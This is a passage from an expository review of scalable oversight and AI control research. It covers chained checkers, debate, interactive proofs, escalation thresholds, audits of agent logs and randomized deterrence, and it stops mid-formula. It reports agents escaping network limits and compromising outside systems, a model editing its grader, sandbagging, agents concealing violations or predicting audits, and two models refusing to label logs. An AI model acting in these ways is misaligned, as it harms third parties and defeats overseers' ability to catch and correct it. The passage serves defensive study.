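The 51.7% figure for Debate is barely better than chance, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. In the other games, by contrast, a player who moves at random almost never wins.

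The remaining differences depend on which side has the advantage when both are equally able, and on how fast each side improves. In Backdoor Code, the Guards began with an advantage, but it shrinks as models improve because their skill hardly rose with general ability while Houdini's rose steeply. In Mafia and Wargames, general ability helped the Guards more than it helped Houdini. This favors a capable overseer, but an overseer 400 points behind lacks that ability.

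All four estimates go beyond what the researchers observed. Their weakest model had a Chatbot Arena rating of 1103 and their strongest 1377, so no two models were more than 274 points apart. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest Houdinis won little more than half their games against the weakest Guards. The estimated 10% success rate for the Guard assumes that the fitted lines continue straight beyond the models tested. The ranking of the games, and the finding that ability can favour either side, are more informative than the percentages.

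### Chains of checkers

A developer can keep promoting newer models to trusted checker. Each checker oversees a slightly stronger model, which then becomes the next checker, up to the model the developer wants to use. Engels and colleagues call this chain nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. The estimates in the table already assume the best number of steps for each game.

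The formula is simplest when both slopes are 1, meaning that 100 points of general ability add 100 points of skill in either role. Let Δg be the gap in general ability between the first Guard and the final Houdini, and Δd the gap between their ratings in the game. At equal general ability, Houdini's rating would exceed the Guard's by Δd − Δg. In a chain of n steps, each Houdini is also Δg/n points more able than its Guard. Putting the sum into the Elo formula and multiplying the n steps together gives:

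P(n) = [1 + 10^((Δd − Δg + Δg/n)/400)]^(−n)

If the general gap is 400 and the domain gap is 0, the final Houdini is much more capable than the first Guard overall but no better at this game. With one step, the exponent is 0, so the chance of success is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. With two steps, the exponent is −0.5, so each step succeeds 76% of the time and the whole chain succeeds 58% of the time (0.76 × 0.76).

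| Steps | General gap at each step | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 133 | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 100 | 85% | 52% |

Adding a step makes each step easier but adds another chance to fail. Going from one step to two raises the success rate of each step by 26 percentage points, which more than makes up for the extra risk. Going from two to three raises it by only 6 points, which is not enough. A Guard in this example wins at most 91% of the time, however small the steps become, because that is its success rate against an equally able Houdini. A chain of ten steps would succeed only about 31% of the time.

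This example assumes that the Guard has an advantage when both sides are equally able. If neither side did, the domain gap would also be 400, and a single step would succeed 9% of the time and two steps 6%. A chain is therefore worth building only if the form of oversight favours the Guard.

The formula also assumes that a successful check makes the next model fully trustworthy, and that one failure makes the whole chain fail. It multiplies the steps' success probabilities as if the steps were independent, although Engels and colleagues acknowledge that errors at one step could affect later ones. Neighbouring models may share errors, for example, and so miss the same flaw at several steps. The researchers' AI models were also only playing an assigned role. Finally, the formula leaves out time. If it takes three months to establish that each new checker is honest, a four-step chain takes a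 year.

### Debate as help for a weak judge

A developer can also help a weaker judge by having two equally capable strong models defend opposite answers, then letting the judge pick the winner. Irving and colleagues proposed this method, called debate, in 2018. The hope is that when one model makes a false claim, its opponent can point out the error. The judge may be able to decide whether one step is wrong even if it can't evaluate the whole argument.

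*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge asks it questions. Debate gave more accurate verdicts on all nine tasks, but consultancy was a weak baseline because the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Debate also beat a judge answering alone, which is a harder test, when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. It helped a little or not at all when the debaters and the judge had the same information.

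*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) begins to explain these mixed results. In its experiments, one model proposed a solution to a coding problem or logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was right. Adding the critic lowered the judge's miss rate by 7 to 10 percentage points in three of five pairings of models. It didn't help in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also checked the work less once a critic was involved, and treated the critic's view as testimony. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could easily test for both problems before relying on debate.

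Elasky and colleagues also found that a single critique gave nearly all the benefit and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. If this holds more widely, most of debate's benefit requires only one extra model response per output. A more cooperative format may suit very weak judges better. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), models worked through their disagreements step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judges' results by 6.3% on average but lowered those of two stronger groups by about 3%.

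What helps human judges may not help weaker models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked judges to choose between two statements on unfamiliar scientific topics before and after reading a debate. Human accuracy rose from 41% to 58%, whereas hearing a single advocate made no significant difference. The people started below the 50% expected from guessing, partly because of mistaken prior beliefs. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. The AI judges had less room to improve because they already knew most of the answers.

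Debate may be more useful in training than these one-off verdicts suggest. A model trained on a weaker judge's marks can learn to give wrong answers that the judge marks highly. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested debate in this setting by training a Gemini model on maths problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the judge's marks kept rising while the model's true accuracy fell. With a critic trained alongside the model, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held up. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

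The gain in peak accuracy is small, but avoiding the later decline matters more, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. An extra round of rebuttal helped when the researchers made the judge even weaker, so the finding that further rounds add nothing may not apply to training. The method took more training steps, and it worked only after the researchers limited the length of critiques, because long ones swayed the judge too easily. It is unclear whether any of this carries over from maths to work without definite answers.

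### Dialogue as an interactive proof

A judge in a debate can still be persuaded of something false. Interactive proofs, an idea from theoretical computer science, offer more protection. A weak verifier questions a powerful prover and accepts its claim only after the answers pass enough checks, however eloquent they are. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) adapts this idea to a person questioning an AI model, allowing for mistakes by both.

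They use three quantities for each check. The first, q, is the highest chance that a false claim passes when the person performs the check correctly. The person does so with probability at least c, and a model defending a true claim gives an adequate answer with probability at least a. If every botched check lets a false claim through, the claim passes a single check with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). For n checks of the same kind, this gives two bounds:

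P(accepting a false claim) ≤ [1 − c(1 − q)]^n

P(accepting a true claim) ≥ (ac)^n

The bound on false claims holds no matter how cleverly the model answers, provided that q and c are correct, but the bound on true claims depends on the model's cooperation.

For some checks, we know the minimum value of q, the chance that the check exposes a wrong answer. For instance, to check a claim that AB = C for large matrices, a person can multiply both sides by a random list of zeros and ones and compare the results. This takes far less work than redoing the multiplication and exposes a wrong product at least half the time, so q is at least 0.5.

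| Checks | Chance of accepting a false claim (at most) | Chance of accepting a true claim (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.5% | 92.3% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 90.4% |
| 6 | 1.7% | 88.6% |

A developer who wants to accept no more than 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones must use exactly five checks. With four, too many false claims could get through, and with six, too many true claims could fail by accident. In practice, even five may not meet both limits, because a reviewer with a fixed amount of time has less for each check as the number of checks grows.

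Small checks are much less useful when each covers only a little of the claim. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, an organiser tests a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts by checking randomly chosen requirements. If only one of 100 requirements is violated, each check has a 1% chance of picking it. Even an organiser who performs 90% of checks correctly would need more than 300 checks to reach the 5% target, compared with 100 to go through the whole list once.

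The theory doesn't supply the values of q, a and c, and nobody has yet measured how reliably people perform such checks. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one model questioned another, but without the checks that the bounds require. On one set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of a stronger model's correct initial answers without revision and 15% of its wrong ones. On a harder set, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was correct. A stronger pair of models did better on the harder set, where the questioner accepted 73% of the correct answers and 37% of the wrong ones. More dialogue therefore doesn't replace questions whose answers the checker can verify.

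### Automated code review in practice

AI already reviews code on a large scale. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that by October 2025, OpenAI's automated reviewer was handling more than 100,000 sets of proposed code changes a day from outside the company, as well as every set from inside it. The reviewer commented on 36% of the sets written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of these comments, compared with 53% of comments on code written by people.

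These figures show that the reviewer often finds something worth changing, but they don't give its miss rate, because nobody knows how many bugs were in the code it passed without comment. The engineers' responses are also an imperfect measure of whether a comment was right, since someone busy may accept a harmless suggestion or ignore a good one.

OpenAI deliberately accepted that the reviewer would miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because engineers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as:

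P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking the comment − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a reviewer's comment takes five minutes to read, saves an hour if it catches a real bug, and wastes another ten minutes if it is a false alarm. The comment is then worth making if it has more than about a 21% chance of being right. If the bug would take only two minutes to fix later, the comment isn't worth making even if it is certainly right. A reviewer guarding against rare but disastrous flaws should tolerate many more false alarms, so settings that suit everyday programming may be wrong for safety.

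The company also tested how much computing effort a review needs. The reviewer found a large share of the known serious bugs with a small fraction of the computing effort that went into writing the code. Extra effort mostly reduced false alarms. Letting the reviewer search the whole code base and run the code also helped it find more critical problems with fewer false alarms. But the test included only bugs that an earlier AI reviewer had reported and people had confirmed, so it provides little evidence about bugs that are hard for both AI reviewers and people to find.

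This is evidence that checking can take less effort than producing, but not that a weaker model can check a stronger one, because the same underlying model wrote and reviewed the Codex code. Using the same model also makes shared errors likely. When the researchers cut the reviewer's effort, its performance fell faster on code by Codex than on code by people. A developer who sets a reviewer's effort by testing it on human code could therefore set it too low for AI-written code, which most needs checking.

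## Choosing which outputs get the expensive check

An automated checker misses some bad outputs and rejects some good ones, so a developer has to decide which of its verdicts an expert should review. Most checkers can give a score, such as a 97% chance that a code change is good, as well as a yes or no. The score might come from a trusted model, a set of tests or a probe on the untrusted model's internal states. The developer can send the doubtful cases to the expert. How doubtful a case has to be depends on how much the expert's check costs and how much harm a mistake would do.

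### A rule with two thresholds

*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) showed that if the scores are accurate probabilities, the best policy is to accept outputs with high scores, reject those with low scores, and escalate the ones in between to an expensive check. This rule comes from comparing the expected losses of the three choices for each output.

Suppose an expensive check costs 10 and is always right, letting a bad output through costs 1,000, and rejecting a good one costs 50. If the probability that an output is good is w, the expected costs are:

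- Accept: 1,000 × (1 − w)
- Reject: 50 × w
- Check: 10

Accepting is better than checking when its expected loss, 1,000 × (1 − w), is less than 10, which means w is above 99%. Rejecting is better than checking when its expected loss, 50 × w, is less than 10, which means w is below 20%. The developer should therefore check every output with w between 20% and 99%. An output with a 90% chance of being good still needs a check, because accepting it has an expected loss of 100. An output with a 15% chance should be rejected without a check, because rejecting it has an expected loss of only 7.5.

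In general, if a check costs c, accepting a bad output costs L and rejecting a good one costs G, the developer should accept outputs that score above 1 − c/L, reject those that score below c/G, and check those in between. The two thresholds move closer together as checks become more expensive. In this example they meet when a check costs about 48. Above that price no output is worth checking, and the developer should accept outputs that score above about 95% and reject the rest.

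Most developers have a fixed oversight budget rather than a price per check. They can use the same rule by assuming that checks cost more than they do. If 500 outputs fall between the thresholds and the experts have time for 200, the developer raises the assumed cost until only 200 remain. Those are the outputs for which a check prevents the most expected loss. Without a check, the better choice for an output scored at 90% is to reject it, with an expected loss of 45. The better choice for an output scored at 98% is to accept it, with an expected loss of 20. The expert should therefore check the 90% output first.

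### Why the score must be calibrated and decisive

A score is *calibrated* if outputs scored 80% likely to be good are good 80% of the time, and likewise for every other score. The rule can fail badly when scores aren't calibrated. Suppose outputs scored at 99.5% are good only 95% of the time. The rule accepts them because their expected cost appears to be 5 each, but it is actually 50, five times the cost of a check.

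Overconfidence of this kind is likely when a developer upgrades the untrusted model. Zhou and colleagues found that a stronger model's errors are harder to catch, so scores calibrated on the old model's work may be far too high for the new model's work.

A calibrated score can still be useless for choosing which outputs to check. If half of all outputs are good, a checker that gives every output 50% is perfectly calibrated, but the rule then sends everything to the expert at a cost of 10 per output. Suppose a second calibrated checker gives half of the outputs 99.9% and the other half 0.1%. Accepting the first half costs 1 per output and rejecting the second half costs 0.05, so the average is about 0.5, one-twentieth as much as with the first checker. The second checker has more of what Kiyani and colleagues call sharpness, meaning that its scores come close to 0 or 1 more often.

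When bad outputs are rare, the harm from a useless checker is less obvious. If 0.5% of outputs are bad, a checker that gives every output a 99.5% chance of being good is again perfectly calibrated, so a developer who tested only for calibration would find no fault with it. But the rule now accepts every output without sending any to the experts, so all the bad ones get through.

### Adjusting the thresholds during use

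In practice nobody knows in advance how well calibrated a checker will be, and its calibration can change from week to week. Kiyani and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm that adjusts the thresholds as it goes. The developer chooses a target miss rate, α, and a target β for the share of good outputs rejected without a check. For each output, the algorithm then works as follows:

1. The cheap checker gives the output a score.
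2. If the score is between the thresholds, the output goes to the expensive check.
3. If the score is above the accept threshold or below the reject threshold, the algorithm usually follows the cheap verdict. With a small probability q, it orders an expensive check anyway.
4. After an expensive check, the algorithm uses the result to move a threshold.

The random checks in the third step are essential because a checker that became too generous could score nearly every output above the accept threshold. Without random checks, the algorithm would then run almost no expensive checks and would not detect its mistakes.

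The accept threshold moves only when an expensive check finds a bad output:

new threshold = old threshold + η × (h − α) / q

Here h is 1 if the output scored above the threshold and 0 if it didn't, η is the step size, and q is the output's chance of being checked. With a target of 5%, a step size of 0.01 and a 10% chance of a random check, a bad output found above the threshold raises the threshold by 0.01 × 0.95 / 0.1, or 0.095. A bad output found in the middle, where every output gets a check, lowers the threshold by 0.01 × 0.05 / 1, or 0.0005.

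These steps balance at the target even though they differ in size. If 5 of every 100 bad outputs score above the threshold, random checks find an average of 0.5 of them, which raises the threshold by an average of 0.0475. The other 95 lower it by the same amount (95 × 0.0005). The threshold rises if more than 5% score above it and falls if fewer do. Dividing by q makes each bad output found by a random check also count for the nine similar outputs that nobody checked. Good outputs move the reject threshold in the same way.

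The guarantee is unusual in assuming nothing about the outputs, the model or the quality of the cheap checker. It holds even if later outputs depend on the results of earlier checks. With probability at least 1 − δ, after N bad outputs the miss rate is at most α plus a margin:

(1 + 2η/q) / (ηN) + √(2 ln(4/δ) / (Nq)) + ln(4/δ) / (3Nq)

The first term comes from the time the threshold takes to settle, and the others come from seeing only a random sample of the mistakes. With a step size of 0.05, random checks on 10% of outputs and 95% confidence, the margin is about 35 percentage points after 1,000 bad outputs and 10 points after 10,000. After 50 it exceeds 100 points, so the guarantee is meaningless. A team that makes 10,000 code changes a week, of which 50 are harmful, would take almost four years to reach the 10-point margin.

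This makes the method much better suited to common errors than to rare and dangerous ones. In tests on maths problems and small Sudoku puzzles, where wrong answers were common, the error rates were much closer to the targets than the guarantee requires. With both targets at 5%, they were between 4.3% and 5.4%.

In the Sudoku test, a language model filled in one digit at a time, and one wrong digit could ruin the puzzle. An inexpensive check scored each digit, and the algorithm determined whether to run an expensive one.

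| Policy | Puzzles solved | Expensive checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive check on every digit | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Algorithm with 1% error targets | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Algorithm with 5% error targets | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Algorithm with 10% error targets | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Cheap check only | 33.6% | 0 |

With 5% targets, the algorithm got 80% of the benefit of checking everything with 39% of the checks. It saved less on the hardest maths problems, where the cheap scores were less decisive. It solved 60% of those problems with 2 expensive checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8 checks.

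The algorithm uses only the score, so its guarantee covers only the average over all outputs. If 95% of a team's bad code changes merely break something and 5% open a security hole, the algorithm could meet its 5% target while missing every security hole. The random checks also use up the budget quickly. If a team accepts nearly all of its 10,000 changes, randomly checking 10% of those it accepts would take almost 1,000 reviews.

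### What a fixed number of reviews can find

Suppose the team has 10,000 code changes, 50 of them harmful, and can afford 200 expert reviews. In this example the reviewers are never wrong, although real reviewers often are. The team has a cheap check with two settings. The looser setting flags 40 of the harmful changes and 5% of the harmless ones. The stricter setting flags 30 of the harmful changes and 1.5% of the harmless ones.

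On the looser setting, the check flags the 40 harmful changes and 5% of the 9,950 good ones, or 538 changes in all. The experts can review only 200 of these. If they choose the 200 at random, they find about 15 harmful changes (40 × 200/538). On the stricter setting, the check flags only 179 changes, so the experts can review every one.

| Policy | Changes flagged | Reviews used | Harmful changes found |
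|---|---|---|---|
| Random review of all changes | None | 200 | 1 |
| Looser setting | 538 | 200 | 15 |
| Stricter setting | 179 | 179 | 30 |

The experts find twice as many harmful changes with the stricter setting, even though it detects fewer of them. But with more than about 400 reviews, they find more with the looser setting, and with 538 they find all 40. A developer who tunes a checker before knowing how many reviews the team can do may therefore choose the wrong setting.

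If the checker gives scores, the team doesn't have to choose between the settings. The experts can start with the most suspicious changes and work down the list until their time runs out. After reviewing the 179 most suspicious changes, they would have 21 reviews left for the other 359 flagged changes, and they would expect to find about 0.6 harmful changes in those 21 reviews.

The team also has to decide what happens to flagged changes that nobody reviews. In the table, the team lets them through. If it blocked them instead, the looser setting would stop all 40 of the harmful changes that the check flagged, but would also block about 312 good ones. At the earlier prices, the total cost would be about 27,600, compared with 37,000 for letting the unreviewed flags through and 21,800 for the stricter setting. Blocking becomes the cheapest of the three if a harmful change costs more than about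 1,600. For sufficiently dangerous actions, a team should therefore tolerate many false alarms and block any flagged action that reviewers don't have time to check.

### How well AI auditors read agents' logs

Investigators face the same problem on a large scale after an incident. In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's internal hacking tests got past their network restrictions and compromised some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts to read, many of them millions of tokens long, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents. They warned that these agents were often unreliable and that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

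*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tests how reliable such auditors are. It uses logs that METR had gathered from frontier models working on software and research tasks, which human reviewers had labelled for misbehaviour. Hall and Thompson gave the logs to GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had tested as auditors a year earlier, and to three newer models, GPT-6 Astra, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They kept METR's original prompt as far as possible so that the results would be comparable. They also added a second set of logs, showing risky actions that agents had taken for real users. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused to label the logs, which is an unexpected obstacle to using frontier models as auditors.

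The auditors searched METR's logs for reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a high score, and sandbagging, in which an agent deliberately does badly to hide what it can do. In one case of reward hacking, OpenAI's o3 model edited the function that graded its work so that it would always pass, and every auditor recognised this as cheating. At a 5% false alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' news summary *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports a catch rate of 98% for GPT-5 on reward hacking and a range of 71% to 81% for sandbagging.

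The sandbagging figures may not apply to models that underperform without being told to. Researchers typically produced the sandbagging cases by telling a model to sabotage its task and then deleting the instructions from its recorded reasoning.

False alarms were a bigger problem than misses. OpenTools reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. A false alarm rate of 5% would produce that ratio if 3% to 4% of the logs contained misbehaviour. If misbehaviour were rarer, the ratio would be worse. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding agent sessions and found severe cases of evading monitoring in about 2% of them, and severe cases of overstating success in a similar share. On those sessions, an auditor that caught 80% of the cases of one of these behaviours, with a 5% false alarm rate, would raise about 420 false alarms for about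 140 real catches.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are unsuitable when catching nearly every case is very important, but extremely useful for estimating how common a behaviour is. To catch the last few cases, a developer has to lower the threshold for flagging, which produces many more false alarms. But a developer can estimate frequency without knowing which flags are correct. If an auditor catches a share s of bad logs and wrongly flags a share f of good ones, the share of logs it flags is F = sp + f(1 − p), where p is the true base rate. Rearranging gives p = (F − f)/(s − f). With an 80% catch rate, a 5% false alarm rate and flags on 20% of the logs, the base rate is 0.15/0.75, or 20%.

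This works much better for common behaviour than for rare behaviour. In that example, changing the false alarm rate from 5% to 4.5% raises the estimate only slightly, to 20.5%. In the code-change example, the looser setting flags about 5.4% of changes, and the formula gives the true base rate of 0.5%. The same error in the false alarm rate would raise this estimate to about 1.2%, more than double the true rate. For behaviour that rare, even estimating the frequency requires many expensive checks to measure the auditor's own errors.

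### Random audits as a test of the cheap check

The experts in the code-change example see only what the cheap check flags. If the check starts missing more harmful changes, they will have fewer flags to review and may conclude that the code has become safer. To find out what the check misses, someone has to examine a random sample of the outputs it passed.

*Confidently Incorrect* (Klain, 2026) describes an Anthropic incident report in which an AI reviewer went through more than 140,000 transcripts and missed the behaviour it was meant to find. The agent's written reasoning had convinced the reviewer that the environment was simulated. The reviewer flagged about 1% of the agent's actions when it could read that reasoning, and about 50% when it saw only the actions and their results.

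If the second set of flags was right, nearly half of the actions that the reviewer had passed were bad. An expert who examined ten of the passed actions at random would have had a 99.9% chance of finding at least one bad one. Random audits are very good at exposing failures this common, as long as the sample includes transcripts from the affected agent. A few dozen transcripts drawn from all 140,000 might have included none from that agent, so a developer should sample separately from each agent and each type of task.

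Audits are much worse at finding rare misses. On the stricter setting in the code-change example, the check passes 9,821 changes, of which 20 are harmful. If the team uses its 21 spare reviews on a random sample of these, it has about a 4% chance of finding a harmful one. If it finds none, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that less than about 13% of the passed changes are harmful. The team would need to audit almost 1,400 changes for a 95% chance of finding a harmful one.

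The team can get more from each audit by giving changes that were nearly flagged a higher chance of selection than changes with excellent scores. Every change must still have some chance of selection, and the team has to correct for the unequal chances when it estimates the miss rate. Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm makes this correction by dividing by q.

A judge who reads one record at a time will miss misconduct that is visible only across many records, as *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (Stein, Brown et al.) points out. For example, an agent might make one small, defensible change to a company's access rules in each of thirty sessions. Each change, on its own, would deserve a high score and pass an audit. To catch this, a developer has to spend some of the budget on groups of related records.

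### Random audits as a deterrent

Economists usually study random audits as a way to discourage misconduct. In an inspection game, an inspector decides whether to inspect and another party decides whether to break a rule. Always inspecting wastes effort on people who comply, while a predictable schedule lets others break the rule between inspections. The inspector therefore does best to inspect at random.

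To deter rule-breaking, the chance of being caught times the penalty must exceed the gain from breaking the rule, a condition that goes back to Gary Becker's work in 1968. If the gain is 10 and the penalty is 1,000, a chance of just over 1% is enough. With people, fines soon reach a limit, because nobody can pay more than their wealth. But an AI developer writes the system's training objective, so the developer can make the penalty as large as it likes.

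In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) model an AI agent that chooses whether to break a rule and how much effort to put into hiding it. In this model, rare audits deter every type of agent if evidence of the violation survives attempts to hide it, the agent can't find out in advance whether an audit is coming, and the developer can impose penalties larger than the loss of the task's reward.

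When agents can erase the evidence of a violation and lose less by doing so than they gain from the violation, some will break the rule despite more audits or larger penalties. The developer then has to preserve better evidence, make hiding harder, or reduce what agents gain by breaking the rule.

If an agent can find out, with some effort, whether an audit is coming, the developer can't make up for fewer audits with ever larger penalties. Below a certain audit frequency, finding out is worth the effort however severe the penalty. A larger penalty makes the information more valuable, so rare audits with severe penalties are the most vulnerable to this problem.

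The Hugging Face incident shows why the size of the penalty matters. According to Gans and Holden, most of the tasks the agents discussed with one another had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and the grader gave credit only for a correct answer. The agents expected that a reviewer might disqualify them for using an unauthorised method, but they could lose only the credit for the task. Suppose success is worth 1 point. An agent that stops honestly gets 0, and an agent that cheats gets 1 if nobody notices and 0 if somebody does. Cheating is therefore never worse than stopping, even if audits catch 99% of cheats.

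The developer could fix this by rewarding honest stopping or by penalizing cheating that is caught. If honest stopping earned 0.3 points, cheating would score better on average only when its chance of going unnoticed was above 30%. If being caught lost the agent 9 points, audits that caught just over 10% of cheats would be enough. Giving credit for stopping also reduces the motive to hide anything, since an agent that stops has nothing to hide.

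Stronger audits can also make the results harder to interpret. In Gans and Holden's model, agents that still break the rules respond to more auditing by hiding their violations better. Suppose agents commit 100 violations and audits catch half of them. Under stronger audits, the agents commit only 40 violations but hide them better, so the audits catch a quarter. Violations fall by 60%, but the number caught falls by 80%, from 50 to 10. A developer who tracked only the number caught would overestimate how well the policy worked.

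All of this assumes that an agent weighs gains against penalties, which real models may not do consistently. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested whether coding agents would cheat, after being told not to, by editing a test file or writing a solution that worked only for the tests. In the preregistered tests, a warning that somebody would review the work deterred one of the models, while a clearly stated rule worked on all of them. Still, about a third of the agents that cheated considered in their reasoning whether they would be caught, and only 27% of the cheating episodes ended with a clear explanation to the user. It would be unwise to rely on the threat of an audit alone, but a clear rule takes almost no effort to add.

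False alarms can weaken deterrence too. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator that uses AI to detect company violations. When human reviewers must confirm each flag and are short of time, buying some AI monitoring can create congestion instead of deterrence, and the false alarm rate matters as much as the amount of detection. The code-change example is similar. On the looser setting, a harmful change has an 80% chance of being flagged but only a 30% chance of being found by an expert. On the stricter setting, both chances are 60%, so an agent that responded to the risk of being caught would have more reason to avoid harmful changes.

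### Guarantees for agents that act step by step

A developer can also build caution into how an agent chooses each action. William Overman and Mohsen Bayati have proposed two ways to do this, with very different guarantees. Both are for cases where the overseers may be less capable than the agent.

The method in Overman and Bayati (2026), *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, starts from a safe fallback action, such as doing nothing or asking a person. The agent proposes several actions and gives each a score U for how useful it is. Several weaker overseers, which might be small models or simple rules, then score each action by their own standards. The method adds up how far each overseer's score for an action differs from its score for the fallback, and calls this total the penalty Δ. The agent takes the action with the highest value of:

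U − λΔ

λ controls how cautious the agent is. Suppose the agent rates a software update at 10 and the fallback at 2, and the update has a penalty of 4. If λ is 1, the update scores 6 and the agent goes ahead with it. If λ is 2.5, the update scores 0 and the agent takes the fallback. The overseers don't need to agree on what the agent should do. But the penalty counts every difference from the fallback, so even an action that the overseers consider safer than the fallback gets a penalty.

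After each action, somebody observes whether it caused harm, and the method changes λ:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a safe one, and α is the highest rate of harm the developer will accept. If α is 5% and the step size is 0.1, a harmful action raises λ by 0.095 and a safe one lowers it by 0.005, so it takes 19 safe actions to offset one harmful action.

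The guarantee follows from adding up these changes. After T actions, the total change in λ equals η times the total loss minus αT. Rearranging gives:

average loss = α + (final λ − initial λ) / (ηT)

Once λ is high enough, the agent always takes the fallback. If the fallback is safe, λ can't keep rising, so the last term shrinks towards zero as T grows. The average rate of harm therefore ends up at or below the target, even if the agent is hostile and its situations are chosen to be as difficult as possible. On a modified set of programming tasks, weaker overseers kept a deliberately misaligned stronger agent close to the target rate. In text-based games, the method greatly reduced unethical actions while largely preserving the agents' scores.

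The guarantee depends heavily on the fallback being safe. Doing nothing is usually safe when an agent is about to propose a code change, but much less so when it is halfway through moving a company's data. The method also allows harm at the target rate and tightens control only after harm has happened, so a low average doesn't protect against a single disastrous action. The developer also has to observe the loss after every action. Detecting hidden flaws takes an expensive check, so a team with 200 reviews for 10,000 actions couldn't run the method as described.

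*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) lets the agent help decide when it needs oversight. At each step, the agent chooses to "play" (act alone) or "ask", and at the same time the human chooses to "trust" or "oversee". If the agent asks and the human oversees, the human can correct the action or shut the agent down. Otherwise, the agent's proposed action goes ahead.

The paper's first theorem gives conditions under which the human is no worse off whenever the agent gains by acting alone. The main condition is that the game has a shared "potential", a single quantity that rises or falls by exactly as much as either player's own payoff when that player changes strategy. If the agent gains by acting alone at some step, the potential must rise by the same amount. The human's payoff is the potential plus a part that depends only on the agent's behaviour. The second condition, called the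 ask-burden assumption, is that this other part doesn't fall when the agent asks less often, so the agent's gain can't lower the human's payoff.

A second theorem covers the case in which both players receive the same reward, with deductions for safety violations and for the effort of asking and overseeing. It shows that some safe pair of strategies uses the least oversight of any safe pair, and that neither player can do better by switching alone to another safe strategy. If the penalty for violations is large enough and a further mild condition holds, the players can reach this pair without being told which strategies are safe.

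In a simple grid world with patches of lava, the agent learned to ask near the lava and the simulated human learned to oversee there. The human knew nothing about the agent's goal and just picked a random action that avoided the lava, but this was enough to prevent every violation. The method also reduced safety violations on tasks such as controlling a smart lock or making financial trades from vague instructions. Two language models with 30 billion parameters played the agent and the human, so the result doesn't show how real people would behave.

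| | *Calibrating Conservatism* | *The Oversight Game* |
|---|---|---|
| What makes the agent more cautious | Overseers' scores and past harm | Its own decision to ask |
| What the theory guarantees | Harm stays at or below a target rate in the long run | The agent's gains from acting alone don't hurt the human |
| What has to be true | A safe fallback always exists, and somebody observes every loss | The players' incentives share a potential, and asking is a burden |
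| What remains unprotected | Harm that happens before caution increases | Anything the agent does without asking |

The guarantee in *Calibrating Conservatism* doesn't depend on the agent's goals, so a developer can apply it to an untrusted model as long as the model can't bypass the method. *The Oversight Game* requires an agent whose incentives already fit the human's closely enough. Overman and Bayati treat this as a requirement the designer must meet by setting the right rewards and penalties. But the designer can't assume that an untrusted model has absorbed those rewards as intended. A model that hasn't can choose never to ask the human, and the game's rules then give the human no way to intervene.

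## Combining a few reliable labels with many weak ones

When an expert checks an output, the developer also gets a reliable label to reuse after dealing with that output. Developers can use a collection of these labels to measure how often a model goes wrong, or to train it to go wrong less. There will never be many expert labels, but a trusted model could label thousands more outputs for the price of one expert's afternoon. Some of those labels would be wrong. These weak labels are less useful for measuring a strong model than one might hope. They are often more useful for training it, though training carries a risk that measurement doesn't.

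### Correcting a cheap average

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of an untrusted model's outputs are good. A trusted model labels 10,000 outputs and approves 92% of them, but it may approve too many. Experts therefore label another 500 outputs, chosen at random, and the trusted model labels the same 500. The experts approve 88% of these and the trusted model approves 91%. The trusted model's approval rate was 3 points too high on this sample, so the developer subtracts 3 points from 92% and estimates that 89% of the outputs are good.

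Statisticians call this method *prediction-powered inference*. Let s be the expert's score for an output (1 for good, 0 for bad) and s̃ the cheap score. Then:

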